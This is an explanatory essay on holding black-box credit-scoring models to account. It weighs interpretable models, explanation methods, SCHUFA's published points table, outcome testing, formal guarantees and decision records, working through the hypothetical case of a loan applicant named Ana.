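The lender would need neither a surrogate nor a rationale if it used an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, it could use a table that gives applicants one point for earning at least 30,000 and one point for not having moved in the past year, and approve anyone with two points. The table would make the same 1,000 decisions as the black box, and anyone who read it could see that Ana missed a point because she had moved in the past year.

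An overseer can also investigate a lender without understanding how its model works, by testing the model's results, asking for proof that the model always behaves in a certain way, or reading records of how people built and used it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that the solution is to design models that people can understand in the first place. The core of the argument is:

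1. If a surrogate matched the black box in every case, the actor could use the surrogate to make the decisions and would not need the black box.
2. If the surrogate does not match in every case, it gives some people a wrong explanation.
3. Interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
4. For high-stakes decisions, actors should therefore use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

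The first premise holds for global surrogates but not for local ones. The rule "refuse anyone who has recently moved" explains Ana's refusal perfectly, but the lender could not use it to decide every application because it ignores income.

The second premise is true, but it is a much weaker objection to a counterfactual that the lender has confirmed on the black box than to an unchecked surrogate.

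Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which is a factual claim. Kim and Doshi-Velez largely accept it for outcomes that involve a lot of chance, where they say people can generally find a model that is both readable and highly predictive. Loan repayment is probably such an outcome, since borrowers lose jobs and fall ill in ways that no application form can predict. Recognising objects in images is different, because neural networks beat other models by a wide margin.

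Kim and Doshi-Velez also give practical reasons why a company might keep its black box. It may have invested years of code and expertise in its existing models, or worry that a readable model would expose trade secrets. Neither reason gives Ana grounds to accept a worse answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that an actor that has to explain everything may reject a more accurate system in favour of one that is easier to defend. That could harm applicants too, because more people may then get the wrong decision.

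### How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured this loss using AUC (area under the curve). The curve shows how the shares of correct and false alarms change as the threshold moves. For a credit model, the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted.

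Suppose three borrowers who repaid scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two who defaulted scored 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a borrower who repaid with one who defaulted. The model ranks five pairs correctly and gets one wrong (0.5 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Selbæk and Hammer trained four types of black box, including random forests and neural networks, on 13 real data sets. On the eight that involved sorting cases into two classes, which AUC requires, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917. An additive spline model, which draws one curve for each feature and adds up the values, reached 0.900. In 1,000 random pairs of cases, one from each class, the black boxes would rank about 17 more pairs correctly than the spline model.

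That drawback is real, but a lender might not face it, because none of the data sets concerned lending. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a well-known set of German credit data because it consisted mostly of yes-or-no columns, which made it unsuitable for comparing explanation methods. The additive model is also only one kind of interpretable model. A small decision tree can express a rule that depends on two features together, which an additive model can only approximate.

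The study's main purpose was to find out how much information explanations contain. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, a reader should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gave for every feature, fitting only a constant. The table shows how well these predictors ranked real outcomes and how closely they matched the black boxes' outputs across all 13 data sets.

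| Predictor | AUC for real outcomes | R² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 | |
| Additive spline model | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.70 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 | 0.71 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

Partial dependence is the model's average output if every case had the same value for one feature and kept its other values. Accumulated local effects instead add up the changes in output from small changes to a feature. LIME did worst partly because its effects were too small. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled them, its R² rose to 0.76.

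They conclude that their results tend to count against Rudin's position, because an actor can keep the black box's accuracy and still convey nearly as much as the additive model would. They add that this does not settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit a decision, contest it and do something about it, none of which they measured.

Their results also support Rudin on one point. They attribute the remaining gap between the explanations and the black boxes to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. An additive explanation leaves these out. A lender that chose a black box for its extra accuracy would then send applicants explanations that omit the source of that accuracy. An additive model has no interactions either, but its curves are the whole model, so an applicant who sees them has seen everything that affected her score.

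Ana's case shows that an additive explanation can fit well overall and still be wrong about one applicant. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary. This applies to the lender's applicants, whose income and moving are independent. The summary starts from the average output of 0.54, adds 0.36 for Ana's income and subtracts 0.54 for her move, which gives 0.36. Its R² across all applicants is 0.91, but the model's output for Ana is 0. The summary cannot show that her income stopped mattering once she had moved.

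### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's switch from about 250 data points to a published points table, on 17 March 2026, put an interpretable model into wide use. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the twelve criteria and the most points each can earn:

| Criterion | Maximum points | How to earn them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 264 | None on record |
| Enquiries and contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | No enquiries |
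| Enquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short term |
| Property loan | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
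| Age of newest revolving credit | 36 | Two years or more, or none |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | A loan successfully repaid |

The maximums add up to 999. People with an unresolved payment disruption get no score at all.

Someone with this table can work out a counterfactual by simple arithmetic, without a surrogate model or access to SCHUFA's systems. According to Mondaq, a person who has just resolved a payment disruption gets 100 points for that criterion instead of 264. If her total is 750, it would have been 914 without the disruption.

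The table would also show Ana that her move counted against her. Moving after 20 years at one address can lower a score by up to 94 points, more than the width of SCHUFA's "good" band, which runs from 709 to 775. The table doesn't show why a long stay should earn so many points. Three of the criteria reward 15 or 20 years of history, which a young adult cannot have, although SCHUFA says that age is not a criterion (Biallo, 2026). In an example from Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an 18-year-old who opens an account with an overdraft, gets a credit card and moves into a flat starts with 655 points. With good conduct, she has 742 after one year and 789 after three.

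The published table covers only part of what lenders can use. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) describes a separate mortgage score with different criteria and weights. Business customers can also buy summary data from a pool of up to 40 attributes, such as how many loans a person has and how much they owe on loans and leases. The magazine accepts that a bank needs more information for a mortgage than for a small consumer loan, but criticizes SCHUFA for advertising complete transparency while offering products that consumers could not see.

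According to *Bericht*, a September 2026 news report on the same findings, SCHUFA sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new general score about 300,000 times. The company denies ever saying there would be only one score, and promises to publish the mortgage score's criteria once that score becomes relevant to consumers. It also says it cannot tell people how lenders use the extra data, because lenders follow their own internal rules.

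Older scores also remain in use. According to *Neuer Schufa Score*, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores were receiving the new score when it started, and the rest have until the end of 2028 to switch. An applicant could therefore calculate her new score correctly while her bank relied on an old one.

Abendzeitung's *Schufa speichert offenbar mehr Daten als bisher bekannt* describes a second store of historical payment data that SCHUFA keeps. SCHUFA says it uses this data only to test scoring methods. Consumers can recalculate their own points, but they cannot use this data to check whether the points predict repayment.

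An interpretable score is therefore enough to explain a decision only if the decision depends on the score alone. If a bank refuses someone with 800 points, the table rules out a low score as the reason, and the bank has to explain what else led to the refusal. If the lender's whole rule is readable, Ana can find out exactly why the lender refused her, but the lender still has to justify the rule.

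### Testing outcomes

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees as ways of holding a system to account. Statistical evidence suits problems where people can define a good outcome exactly and can accept some bad outcomes while they collect evidence. For example, it can justify an automatic landing system that has fewer accidents than human pilots, even if nobody can explain a particular landing.

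Outcome testing measures how well a system performs overall and for each group the testers think to compare. Kim and Doshi-Velez divide it into checks before a product's release and monitoring afterwards. Neither requires anyone to understand the model or reveal its internals, and monitoring still works when the company makes small updates. Monitoring can also show that error rates have shifted, which may mean current applicants no longer resemble those in the training data.

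Simple tests can work very well when the tester knows what kind of fault to look for. The script that competed with GPT-6 Astra on the stroke models found all 24 planted flaws using only queries. At Ana's lender, comparing approval rates between people who have moved and people who haven't would reveal the gap immediately.

Testing whether the rule is justified takes longer. The lender has no repayment records for the 60 higher earners it refused, so a regulator might require it to lend to them as a trial. If three of the 60 defaulted, the default rate would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 14%. The regulator could not tell from this whether recent movers were riskier than other borrowers with similar incomes. It would need more applicants, more time or data from other lenders.

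Even a large trial would not explain one person's refusal. If 20% of recent movers defaulted, the lender would have a reason to be cautious about the group, but Ana still could not tell whether the model had refused her for moving or for something else, such as an error in her payment history. Outcome testing therefore can't establish whether a particular refusal was wrong, though it is enough when the overseer wants to know whether a system should remain in use, or when the law compensates people for harm regardless of how it happened.

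### Guarantees by design

A guarantee answers the question of whether a model could ever behave in a certain way. Developers can sometimes build a model so that a property holds for every possible input, including ones that no test has tried. Kim and Doshi-Velez give the example of a credit score that never falls when income rises. This property is called monotonicity. If a and b are two incomes and r stands for all the other features,

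f(a, r) ≤ f(b, r) whenever a ≤ b

Logistic regression has this property if the weight for income is zero or positive. More complex models need special structures or training methods to ensure it.

Another guarantee limits how sharply the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two applications and L is a fixed number. Suppose that, with this L, the score can change by at most 0.01 for each thousand of income. If the threshold is 0.70, an applicant who scores 0.50 knows that she would need at least 20,000 more in income to get the loan, if nothing else in her application changed. She doesn't know whether 20,000 more would be enough, or whether any increase would be.

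Ana's lender already satisfies the first guarantee, that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Yet its model refuses Ana at every income. The guarantee would reassure someone worried about being penalised for a pay rise, but it doesn't show what counted against Ana.

A guarantee that moving has no effect would be more useful to her, provided it covered the right inputs. The lender could prove that the model never receives the feature that records a move, but if the model still received the change of address, it could treat people who had moved exactly as before. Guarantees hold only for what somebody has defined, which is why Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider them the gold standard for problems that people can specify completely and a poor fit for most others.

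Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. A developer might prove that error rates for two groups will stay close if future applicants resemble past ones, but the proof would no longer apply if the lender entered a new market. Kim and Doshi-Velez add that forcing a model to satisfy a property everywhere may make it less accurate than one that satisfies it nearly always. A guarantee is enough when the dispute is about the exact property proved and the overseer has confirmed that the lender uses the model the proof covers.

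### Records of how people built and used the system

Records can show who chose a rule, what they knew and whether they followed their own procedures. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that explanations of models leave out much of this. A problem may start with the purpose of the system, a mistaken assumption in its design or the way staff use its output. They propose keeping records from the time an organisation commissions a system until after its decisions have taken effect, so that outsiders can review both the process and individual decisions. They call this reviewability.

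The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges examine how a public body reached its decision. Cobbe and colleagues do not want to impose public-sector standards on private companies, but they think the same broad view would help in both sectors. For Ana's lender, useful records might cover:

- the purpose of the model and the definition of default used to train it
- the source of the data about moves, and who decided to include it
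- the tests that staff ran, including any on higher earners who had moved
- the data, model version and output for each application, and any change made by an employee.

Organisations may fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter. Cobbe and colleagues call this unwitting opacity. They also warn of the opposite problem: an organisation may supply so much material, or present it so badly, that the overseer cannot find what it needs. A regulator should therefore say in advance which records it expects.

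Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) gives another reason why explanations matter to people other than the person affected. In a large organisation, some people set goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases. They all need explanations from one another. At Ana's lender, the directors might ask for fewer defaults, and the data team might train a model to achieve that, but the model might refuse people the directors would have approved.

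Strandburg compares the second step to rulemaking by a public agency, which has to explain the rules it adopts. A company can explain many aspects of a tool's design, function and use even if nobody can follow the model itself, and Strandburg concludes that this information can serve many of the same purposes as explanations of ordinary rules. But an inscrutable model makes it harder to judge whether the criteria will suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together. Higher earners who have just moved make up only 6% of the lender's applicants, so a credit expert who could not read the rule might easily approve the model without thinking about them.

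Development records can suggest a problem without proving it. Kim and Doshi-Velez give the example of a self-driving car trained only in sunny places. The training records would give an overseer reason to ask about snow, but someone would have to test the car to find out how it handles it. Similarly, a record that the lender never tested its model on recent movers would not show that the model treats them badly.

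A decision log is more specific, but it usually shows the model's inputs and output, not which input made the difference. It can settle a dispute on its own if the fault appears in the log. For example, it might show that the lender wrongly entered Ana's income as 3,400, or that a minimum credit score ruled her out before the model ran. If the log shows that everything went as intended, she still needs to know how the model used her data.

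### Answering Ana and answering the regulator

Ana could get a satisfactory answer from the decision log, the preserved model and one changed query. A data protection authority could confirm from the log that the lender used the right facts about her and that the model produced the decision. It could then rerun her application without the move and find that the model approves it. To justify the refusal, the lender would also have to produce evidence that recent movers with similar incomes default more often.

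This works if somebody suspects that the move affected the decision. If nobody does, the authority could change each of the 2,500 variables in turn, which would take 2,500 queries if it tried one alternative value for each. That would be enough for Ana, but not for the 40 applicants who earn under 30,000 and have also moved, because they would get a loan only if both facts changed. Testing every pair of variables would take more than three million queries. If the lender used the two-point table, all of these applicants could find the answer themselves.

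A regulator concerned with all 60 higher earners who had moved would first break down approval rates by income and whether applicants had moved, which would identify the group. It would then use paired queries to confirm that the move itself caused the refusals. Development records would show who introduced the feature and whether anyone checked its effect on higher earners. Repayment data, from a trial if necessary, would help the regulator decide whether the rule was justified.

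If the rule was not justified, the regulator could order the lender to remove the record of the move, and any other record that reveals it, from the model's inputs and to prove that the new model receives neither. The regulator could then rerun the 60 applications and keep monitoring approval rates for people who move, in case another feature starts to have the same effect.
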